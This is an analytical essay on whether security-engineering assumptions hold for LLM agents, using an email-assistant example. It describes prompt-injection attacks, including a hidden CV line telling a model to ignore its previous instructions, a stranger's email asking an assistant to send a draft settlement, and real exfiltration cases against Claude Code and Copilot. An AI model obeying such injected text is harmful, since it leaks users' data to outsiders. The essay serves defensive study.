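# Do the assumptions of security engineering hold for AI systems that decide by learned reasoning?

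## What does security engineering take for granted about software?

Security engineering is the branch of computing concerned with keeping systems working as their owners intend while someone tries to make them do something else. Many of its concepts date from the 1970s, when armed forces, universities and companies shared large computers among users who had no particular reason to trust one another. Engineers developed these concepts for programs, whose behaviour one person writes in code and another can read, test and correct.

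An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its outputs cause actions such as sending mail or running commands. Ordinary code carries out those actions, but the model chooses them, based on what it learned from examples and whatever text it has just read. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, files and source code, and apply security methods designed for ordinary programs. Those methods depend on assumptions about software that engineers seldom had reason to write down.

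### The basic vocabulary

A system is secure only relative to a threat model, which states what the defenders want to protect, from whom, what the attacker can do, and which components the defenders trust. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, contrasted two threats. In the older one, the attacker is an outsider who has to get past physical barriers, procedures and protected communication lines, and everybody inside holds the same clearance. In the newer one, the attacker is a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write and run programs on the machine, so a barrier around the building doesn't help. The Air Force needed defences inside the machine because it wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, partly to save money. Anderson thought sharing might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running its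 classified systems.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests must be checked as they cross, because the two sides do not deserve equal trust. On a shared computer, a trust boundary separates each user's program from the operating system. The check applies a policy, which is an explicit statement of the actions and information flows the system allows. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's study, gives the example of an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list, but only for his own flights. Anderson represented this kind of policy as a matrix, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, device or program, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

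A matrix controls who may open a file, but not what happens to the contents afterwards. Information-flow control does restrict later use, by labelling data by origin or sensitivity and limiting where labelled data may go or what it may influence. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification of every input to a program and marked the output with the highest classification among the inputs so far. A related term is provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from.

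The component that applies the policy is the reference monitor. It checks every security-relevant request, and nothing can bypass it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does this work:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The last requirement is the one engineers most easily neglect. Anderson argued that if nobody can establish that the monitor works in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system. He tried the requirements on a commercial Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system could not qualify as the monitor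 either, because it and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Penetration exercises against the system had succeeded repeatedly. Anderson put little weight on such exercises as proof of safety, though, because a system's security is still unknown after a team of hired attackers fails to get in.

The reference monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" means that security depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, defines the base as the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The policy should hold even if everything outside the base is faulty or hostile. For example,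 an operating system kernel must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew up eight design principles for such mechanisms, and three of them matter most for agents.

*Least privilege* means that each program and user gets only the permissions needed for the task. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to audit if a privilege is misused.

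*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. The system must therefore have a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, since whether a request is proper can depend on who makes it.

*Economy of mechanism* is the principle behind a small trusted base. A mistake that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try such paths. Only close inspection finds it, and people can closely inspect only small designs.

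Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings, not as absolute rules. A design that departs from one deserves a second look, but it may still be sound.

### Six assumptions

The definitions above work only if software meets six conditions. For example, a monitor can compare a request with a policy only if somebody set the policy before the request arrived, and engineers can verify a trusted base only against a description of what it should do.

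| Assumption | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|
| Behaviour has a specification. | A payroll program computes tax by a written formula, and a tester can compare every result with it. |
| Code and data stay apart. | The operating system marks a region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run what an attacker sends in as data. |
| Precedence among rules is explicit. | A typical firewall goes through its rules from the top and applies the first that matches. |
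| Programs can validate their inputs. | A booking form accepts a date in a fixed format and rejects everything else. |
| Developers can fix each program's permissions in advance. | The developer of an Android app selects the permissions it needs from a set list, and the user sees them at installation. |
| The adversary is outside the program. | An online shop defends its checkout code against hostile visitors and does not treat that code as a suspect. |

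Ordinary software often violates these assumptions. Attackers get round the memory rule by stringing together fragments of code that are already in executable memory. For years they also typed commands in the database language SQL into web forms and had the database run them, an attack called SQL injection. But in ordinary software, an engineer can usually find where an assumption fails and make it true again with a fix there. The fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. The database can then never interpret the text as an instruction, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

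The assumption about the adversary was never quite safe. Anderson worried about trap doors, hidden ways in that a programmer might leave in an operating system written outside Air Force control. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines *confinement* as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. So the field has tools for hostile programs, but someone must first decide to treat a program as suspect, and companies do not normally do that with software they installed to do their own work.

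### How an agent works

The shortest current definition of a large language model (LLM) agent comes from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts it. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The scaffolding, also called the runtime or harness, is ordinary code.

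A developer might give a company's email assistant three tools: one reads the user's mail, one searches the company's files, and one sends replies in the user's name. An employee types an everyday request: "Summarise my pending legal mail." *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains agents with a similar example, in which a user wants a summary of information from recent emails about some event. The assistant would go through these steps.

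1. **The runtime assembles the context.** The context is all the text the model reads before its next output. At the start it holds the developer's instructions (the *system prompt*), descriptions of the three tools, anything the assistant has stored in memory from earlier sessions, and the employee's request.
2. **Software splits the text into tokens.** A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each one corresponds to an integer, its position in the model's fixed vocabulary. From here on the model works with one long sequence of integers.
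3. **The model predicts the next token.** Given the sequence so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one on the basis of those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the output is complete.
4. **The runtime parses the output.** The output may be a message for the user, in which case the work is over. Or it may be a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here perhaps the mail reader and the search term "legal". The model runs nothing itself. The runtime reads the call and executes it.
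5. **The runtime adds the result to the context.** If the search finds twelve messages, the text of all twelve now follows the employee's request.
6. **The loop repeats.** The model reads the longer context and produces its next output. It may look up a contract that one of the messages mentions, or it may write the summary.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, including two details that matter for security. First, each new context begins with the whole of the previous one, so text that enters at one step stays in the context at later steps, at least until the context grows too long and the runtime replaces it with a condensed version. Second, every item in the initial context has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest priority to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant.

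Pirch and colleagues write the loop as a sixteen-line algorithm. At its core, the algorithm sends the list of messages to the model and adds the output to the list. If the output is a tool call, the runtime executes it and adds the result too. Their example is a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet, but the same algorithm would work for the legal mail, because nothing in it refers to weather, law or when it is proper to send a message. An auditor who read all the email assistant's code would therefore learn what actions it can take, but very little about which ones it will take in a given situation.

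### Prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. David C describes the vulnerability as a mistake developers make when they combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. One candidate has used a hidden line in the CV to instruct the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

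NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In *direct* prompt injection, the system's primary user types instructions meant to override those of a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party who does not interact with the application directly controls something it will read, such as a web page or a document, and the victim is often the user. The CV attack is indirect. From here on, "prompt injection" without an adjective means the indirect form, text that an outsider places in material the agent reads, meant to make the agent act against its user's or developer's wishes.

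To attack the email assistant, a stranger might write to the employee under the subject line of a real dispute. Near the bottom of the message, the stranger asks any automated assistant to search the company's files for the draft settlement and send it to the address above. The employee may never open the message, but the assistant fetches it at step 4 with the other pending legal mail, and the request enters the context at step 5. The model may ignore the request or act on it. Either way, the stranger needed no account, password or flaw in the mail software, only the ability to send an email, which the company wants people to have. This stranger does not quite match either of Anderson's two attackers, since the stranger stays outside the company's systems and the assistant brings the text in.

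Such attacks have worked on real products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses one against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attacker hid instructions in a code file that told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file on the developer's computer, then run `ping`, a harmless network utility, with the keys as part of the address. To look up that address, the computer sent a query containing the keys to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but Anthropic had put `ping` on the list of commands that didn't need it.

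### Where the assumptions meet the assistant

The assistant's tools are ordinary software, so a specification can cover them. A tester can confirm that the send function delivers the right text to the right address. The assumption of specified behaviour is harder to sustain at step 4, where a model output becomes a call to that function, because no line of code states when the assistant should send a reply. The nearest thing to a specification is a paragraph of English in the system prompt, together with whatever the model learned in training. A list of approved actions would not be enough either, because, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what purpose it serves. Sending the draft settlement to an outside law firm is routine if the employee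 asked for it but a leak if the instruction came from a stranger's email, and the send function may receive identical arguments in both cases.

Code and data mix at steps 1 and 5, when the developer's rules, the employee's request and the twelve messages end up in one sequence of tokens. These texts come from people with different authority, so they need an order of precedence. Suppose the system prompt forbids sending confidential documents outside the company, the employee wants only a summary, and in one of the messages the head of the legal department asks whoever handles the case to send the other side a copy by noon. The roles that Bolin lists partly set this order for Codex, but his list of four has no separate rank for text inside a tool result, which is how mail reaches the assistant.

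Input validation belongs at the mailbox, where a mail server can verify that a message comes from the domain it names and reject a malformed attachment. Those checks have definite answers. But the body of the message is free prose, and honest legal mail consists largely of requests, deadlines and instructions, so a check on the body would have to evaluate its meaning.

The company grants permissions before any of this, when it installs the assistant and gives it the right to read, search and send. Nobody knows then what employees will ask for. To summarize pending mail, the assistant needs to read and perhaps search, but not send. If the employee next asks it to answer the two most urgent messages, it also needs to send.

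The most obvious adversaries are people who can get text into the mailbox, which is almost anyone. It is harder to decide where to place the model, and published threat models disagree. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), an analysis of a popular open-source agent, puts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) inside the trusted computing base and leaves attacks on them out of scope. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, treats the host application and the enforcement mechanism as trusted, but not the plans a model generates. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as the untrusted user of an operating system, with the runtime as its kernel. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and counts the model as a possible attacker of the trusted base. If the model is inside the base, the email assistant's policy holds only as long as the model behaves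 well, but if it is outside, other components have to enforce the policy.

NIST's 2026 request for information is one reason to take the wider view. It lists adversarial attacks and planted backdoors among the risks of agents, along with a separate class in which an uncompromised model still threatens security through its behaviour, for instance because it meets a goal as literally stated but misses the purpose. Such an assistant could send the draft settlement to the wrong people even if no message in the mailbox was meant to deceive it.

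## Is the difficulty randomness or the lack of a specification?

Randomness does not seem to be the main reason agents are hard to secure. Engineers now know how to remove it, with some loss of speed, and the stranger's email from the previous section could still work. Non-determinism is nevertheless a common explanation. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences inside an agent cannot give strong guarantees because a language model's reasoning is "inherently nondeterministic" and open to manipulation. Microsoft (2025), describing how it protects its own products, attributes prompt injection to probabilistic modelling, random generation and the flexibility of language.

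### Three properties that "non-deterministic" runs together

A system is *deterministic* if the same input always produces the same output. It is *specified* if a contract states, for every input, which output or outputs are right. It is *predictable under small changes* if a slight change to the input that should not matter much does not change the output much. A system can have any of these properties without the others.

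| System | Deterministic | Specified | Predictable under small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Yes | Yes | Mostly: one more euro of salary changes the tax by cents |
| Cryptographic hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file | Yes | Yes | No: changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint |
| Generator of secret keys | No | Yes: every key must be equally likely | Does not apply, since it takes no input |
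| Language model with all randomness removed | Yes | No | No |

Security engineers rely on hash functions and key generators, even though hash functions are very sensitive to small changes in their input and key generators are random by design. Both have a specification. A hash function's specification determines the correct output for every possible file, so testers never have to guess it from the output for a similar file. A language model has no such specification, so testers can only learn about untested inputs by generalising from tested ones, and sensitivity to small changes makes that less reliable.

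### Where the randomness comes from

The randomness enters when software picks each token according to the model's probabilities. The model gives each token a score s, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the *temperature*, a setting the developer chooses. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory no randomness remains.

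In practice, some variation remains even when a model always picks the highest-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the American AI company Thinking Machines, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it cancels the two large numbers first, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest order of addition depends on the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one, and all the later text follows from that choice.

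To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

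### A deterministic model can still be fooled

Suppose the company runs its email assistant on such a server at temperature zero, and the stranger's message asks for the draft settlement, as before. If the assistant sends the file in a given context, it will send it every time that context comes up. A stranger with access to the same model can test wordings privately until one works, then send it once. The attack may still fail because the stranger does not know what other messages are in the mailbox, but it will no longer fail by chance.

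Randomness can help the defender a little. One entry in vuln.today's *CWE 1427*, a list of prompt-injection flaws, rates an attack as highly complex and counts "non-deterministic model compliance" among the practical limits on exploiting it.

Christodorescu and colleagues make the most careful case that a probabilistic component undermines the trusted computing base, but their three reasons for concern can also apply to a deterministic one. They compare relying on a probabilistic component to building a memory defence on hardware that blocks execution only most of the time. Their first reason is that a reference monitor that correctly refuses access 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. This is the only reason that involves randomness, and even here the 1% could be a fixed set of inputs on which a deterministic monitor is always wrong. The second is that nobody can prove that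 a language model will always enforce a policy. The third is that models compute with continuous quantities, so attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. These last two reasons apply in full to a model that always gives the same output for the same input.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) contrasts agents with "deterministic software" because agents' behaviour emerges from weights, prompts and inputs from the environment. This, too, would be true of agents without randomness.

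Microsoft sorts its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. It counts Prompt Shields, a classifier it trained to recognise injected instructions, as probabilistic. But a classifier can return the same verdict on the same text every time and still miss an attack. Microsoft's distinction is useful, but it is about whether a defence guarantees that an attack will fail, not whether the defence behaves randomly.

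### What cryptography has and agents lack

Cryptography needs randomness. If encrypting a message under a given key always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could tell when the sender repeated a message. Cryptographers can still put numerical limits on an attacker's chances of success, but they need two things to do it.

The first is a contract, usually written as a game. The attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can do noticeably better.

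The second is an assumption that a proof can rest on. The proof typically shows how to turn any successful attack into an efficient method for solving some mathematical problem, one that experts have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. The assumption may be wrong, but it is a single public statement, and mathematicians can try to disprove it directly without looking at any product.

The email assistant has no contract. A contract would have to define a wrong disclosure, which depends on what the employee wanted and who was entitled to ask. No one knows of a hard problem that an attacker would have to solve to fool the model. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on such a component may be impossible.

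Formal definitions are still possible, and they can follow the cryptographic pattern closely. Let φ be a yes-or-no judgement on the combination of a request, the rest of the context and the model's output. Without an attacker, the output satisfies φ with probability at least p. In the security game, the attacker chooses the request and the context, perhaps after inspecting the model's weights, and wins if the output fails φ. The attacker's *advantage* is the probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate allowed when there is no attacker. The system is secure to level ε if no feasible attacker has an advantage greater than ε.

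This definition can handle randomness because p and ε are already probabilities. It also lets engineers divide the work. If one model proposes outputs and another accepts or rejects them, and each meets a definition of this kind for its own part of φ, engineers can prove that the pair meets one for all of φ.

The difficulty is in φ, because no program can compute whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless in every context. Someone has to judge, and people will disagree. The proof about the pair is sound, but it assumes that each part is secure, which nobody has proved for a general-purpose model with any useful ε. Narrower judgements are more promising. For example, ordinary code can check whether a message is going to an address outside the company, so engineers can enforce that part of the contract even though they can't write the rest. Turning an employee's request into such rules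 is a separate problem, discussed later with permissions.

### The arithmetic of repeated attack

Without a proof, a defender has to work with the rate at which attacks succeed, and even if that rate is low, an attacker who tries many times may have a high chance of succeeding at least once. Let p now be the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

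| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 2¹²⁸ (guessing a 128-bit key) | about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ | about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ |

A thousand attempts is not many for an attacker who can send email automatically. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest that Microsoft ran to test defences against prompt injection, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts. With that many independent attempts, even a success rate of one in 100,000 would give about a 98% chance of at least one success. (These values of p are illustrations. Measured rates for current models belong with the question of whether a model can keep instructions apart from data.)

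Attempts are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of the next. The attempts in a real attack are not independent. If the model is deterministic and the context does not change, sending the same message a hundred times is no better than sending it once. The company may also notice the early failures and block the sender.

More often the assumption makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an adaptive attacker learns from failure. If the assistant replies that it cannot share the settlement, the stranger learns that it read the request and can try another wording. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure raises that chance by a twentieth of its current value. By the hundredth attempt, the chance is about 12.5%, and the probability of at least one success in those hundred attempts is 93%, compared with 9.5% for an attacker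 who learns nothing.

An attacker who guesses a 128-bit cryptographic key wrongly learns almost nothing, because the guess rules out only one of 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Cryptographic games normally let the attacker choose each question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones, so the bound on the attacker's success already covers adaptation. Designers can widen the margin by lengthening the key, since each extra bit halves the chance that a guess is right. Developers of language models can lower p with more training, but they have no setting with a comparable guarantee.

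### Testing and patching a tendency

When a tester finds a fault in a payroll program, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines, change them, and add a test that fails if the fault returns. If an email assistant sometimes obeys strangers, the fault is a tendency spread over billions of learned numbers. A programmer can't fix it by changing particular lines, and a test can only estimate how often it occurs.

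Such estimates need a lot of data. If 300 attempted injections all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, since a 1% rate would produce 300 straight failures only one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even then, the figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 1,000 tokens, and the attacker can choose one unlike any the tester tried. Anderson's doubt about what a failed penetration exercise proves applies more strongly here.

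A failure that has been found once can be hard to reproduce. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes this problem from inside Google, which pays outside researchers for reports of flaws. Even with a clear written report and a video, staff sometimes could not reproduce the behaviour. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the flaw appeared about once in a hundred tries and they should keep going. Closely related models also responded differently to the same query, and an issue could vanish and come back as the tuning changed. Deterministic serving would help staff reproduce a flaw, at least when they can recover the exact context, but it would not help with differences between models or changes in tuning.

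The same division applies to patches. Zenity, a security company, found a way to extract data through agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and Microsoft fixed it in April 2025. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the fix stopped the attack as Zenity had described it. But Zenity warned that classifiers and blacklists would not be enough, because an attacker can reword the request.

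A patch to the code around the model can do better. Researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an injection could make Copilot display an image whose web address contained the user's data, so that loading the image sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft says it blocked that route deterministically, then looked for variants and blocked other routes too, such as certain untrusted links. The model may still obey the injected text, but the data can no longer leave that way. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* criticizes guardrails of this sort for treating "a symptom, not the disease". The criticism is fair up to a point, but the leak is what would have harmed the user. The approach's weakness is that engineers have to find every route by which data can leave.

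### When is a prompt injection a vulnerability?

Software companies coordinate their repairs through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. Many of the organisations that assign identifiers are vendors, which assign them to flaws in their own products. The assigning organisations follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect in August 2026.

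The rules are broad enough to cover learned behaviour. A vulnerability can be a set of "conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an implicit one, so a report need not point to a faulty line of code. Assigners must not base their decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI. They should issue an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards issuing one when the decision is unclear.

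Other CVE rules fit less well. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability, so a new wording that gets past an injection filter would usually not get its own identifier. Assigners also count flaws separately only if developers can fix them independently. That works for bugs in two different functions, but if two differently worded injection emails succeed against the same assistant, it may be unclear whether one round of training would fix both. The CVE Program recommends a single identifier when this is unclear.

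Another rule covers flaws that a product inherits by using another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each vulnerable product gets its own identifier. If there is none, they all share one. Applying this rule to prompt injection means deciding something close to whether anyone can build a safe application on a language model. According to the official description of the weakness, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often has no way to tell which language in a prompt is malicious. But the minutes of the CVE Board (2025) record that a working group drafting guidance on AI found most issues in the applications, not the models.

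Assigners have issued vulnerability identifiers product by product. By late 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection entry. One of them, in the software-development platform GitLab, let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue. Its record, which CIRCL dates to February 2025, lists the affected and fixed versions, as it would for a bug in ordinary code.

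Vendors judge prompt injections mainly by their consequences. Microsoft reasons that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, so influence alone is not a flaw. It considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an unintended action, and has rejected some reports on that basis. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* describes four reports from the engineer John Russell that Microsoft said did not meet its criteria, including injections that exposed Copilot's system prompt. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes another rejection from 2025, in which the vendor said the attack was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate it.

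Microsoft treated a later case very differently. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a specially written link could inject a prompt into Copilot and extract the user's data. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) classes the flaw as critical and notes that Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

In its first year of paying for reports about generative AI, Google similarly excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its guardrails. Brown and Jaycox explain that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, that staff struggled to decide when two of them were duplicates, and that there may be infinitely many for any model. The programme still received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, roughly the same proportion as for Google's other software.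 In October 2025, Google started a dedicated programme with rewards of up to $30,000. The qualifying examples in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* all have effects outside the conversation. In one, an injected prompt unlocks someone's front door, and in another, it sends the attacker a summary of the victim's email.

These criteria let existing processes continue, but they make no one responsible for the underlying tendency. If an assistant obeys strangers one time in a thousand and currently has no tool that could do harm, there is nothing to report. The same tendency becomes a vulnerability when the company adds a send function, although the model has not changed. Professional Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have proposed separate bounty and disclosure programmes for bypassed safeguards, which would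 at least provide a way to report such findings. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, wants a standard form for AI flaws with details of the system, timestamps and steps to reproduce the problem. For a learned tendency, the form would also need the exact model version, the temperature, the full context, and the number of attempts and successes.

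## Can a language model keep instructions apart from data?

A language model can learn to read an email without following instructions in it, and the strongest models of 2026 do so in nearly every test. Nobody can guarantee this, though, because only the model's training keeps instructions separate from data. Databases and processors, by contrast, use a separate mechanism that an attacker's text cannot alter.

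### How databases and processors do it

Suppose a shop's website lets visitors search for products by name, and its code carelessly pastes whatever they type into the middle of an SQL command. The database receives the result as one string and parses it from the characters alone. A visitor can type a quotation mark to end the product name early, then add a command of their own. The database will run it because nothing in the string shows which characters came from the programmer.

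With a parameterised query, the code first sends the command with a placeholder where the product name belongs. The database parses this template, which determines what the command will do, including which table to read and which column to compare. It then puts the visitor's text in the placeholder. Because parsing is already over, if the visitor enters SQL, the database compares it with the product names like any other text and finds no match.

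The operating system marks memory as writable or executable, and processors rely on those marks. As Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, the processor does not guess from the bytes whether they are code. An attacker who chooses the bytes still cannot choose how the memory holding them is marked.

Bhattarai and Vu, who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, define separation by three requirements:

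- The channel an input arrives on, or some fixed property of its format, determines whether it is a command or data. Its content does not.
- The system can check this classification before it executes anything, and an attacker's input cannot change it.
- Nothing classified as data can trigger an operation reserved for commands.

Parameterised queries meet all three.

### One stream of tokens

The word "send" might appear twice in the email assistant's context, once in the developer's rule against sending confidential files outside the company and once in a stranger's request for one of those files. The model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Both occurrences of "send" get the same list, because the model looks them up in the same table regardless of who wrote them.

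The model then mixes information between positions, a step called attention. At each position it computes a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones, with weights that depend on the text. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the sum into two parts:

new vector = Σ αⱼvⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼvⱼ (untrusted positions)

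Here vⱼ carries the information from position j, and αⱼ is its weight. The model computes every output, including the first token of a tool call, from sums like this one. If developers set the weights on untrusted text to zero, the assistant could not summarise the mail.

Runtimes mark where each party's text begins and ends, usually with special tokens. If outsiders can produce those tokens, they can fake a boundary, so careful software never converts outside text into them. But even a genuine marker is only another input to the model's computation, and it affects the output only as far as training has taught the model to respond to it.

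Using position to separate instructions from data has the same weakness. The developer's rules come first in the context, and no email can move ahead of them, so a model can often infer who wrote what. But the email is still part of the computation and can affect the model's output.

Zverev and colleagues (2025) built a measure of how well models separate instructions from data. According to Pant and colleagues, no model in that study separated them well, and neither better prompts nor extra training helped much.

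### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because engineers who accept the comparison will expect a complete fix. A database engine separates instructions, which it carries out, from data, which it stores or uses in a query. A language model only predicts the next token. Engineers can train a model to prioritise instructions, highlight the data for it or try to detect attacks, but all these methods try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

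David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. He does not expect such a repair for language models, so he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

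He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had adopted SQL databases and done little about the risk. Defaults improved only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application, and there is no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt later.

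David C states his conclusion cautiously and bases it on how models work, not on a proof. Two papers from 2026 try to prove it.

### A proof about wording and origin

Pant and colleagues start from a property they call *semantic-faithful control*. It concerns a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. If two untrusted inputs mean the same thing, those decisions must be the same for both. An assistant that ignores the stranger's request in plain English must therefore also ignore it in an unusual encoding, or with a string of meaningless characters at the end. In symbols, with s for the trusted text, u and u′ for untrusted texts, and C for the control decisions:

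if u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

The theorem covers architectures that meet three conditions:

- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same representations and the same attention.
- The architecture has no mechanism, out of users' reach, that keeps the two apart.
- The control decisions come out of this shared computation.

Under these conditions, Pant and colleagues conclude, nothing inside the shared computation can guarantee perfect semantic-faithful control.

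One part of the argument concerns provenance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to pick trusted or untrusted text, then shows you a vector the model computed from it. You have to say which kind of text it came from. Your lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are. It is 0 if they have identical distributions, which makes your guess no better than the coin. It is 1 if they don't overlap at all, and then you need never be wrong. If TV is 0.98, the error is ½ × 0.02, or 1%.

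Pant and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in published system prompts and in 50,000 user messages, using the vocabularies of three models. The two distributions overlapped by 0.52 to 0.55. This overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so anyone guessing from a single token whether it came from a system prompt or a user message would be wrong at least 26% to 27% of the time.

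A model has much more information to use, since it sees each token in context. Pant and colleagues therefore also examined vectors from inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using a different measure of distance. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They conclude that the two kinds of text overlap at every layer. But their measure can't be converted into total variation distance, and two distributions with no overlap could produce the same values. The theorem assumes that these deeper vectors overlap, and Pant and colleagues state this as an assumption.

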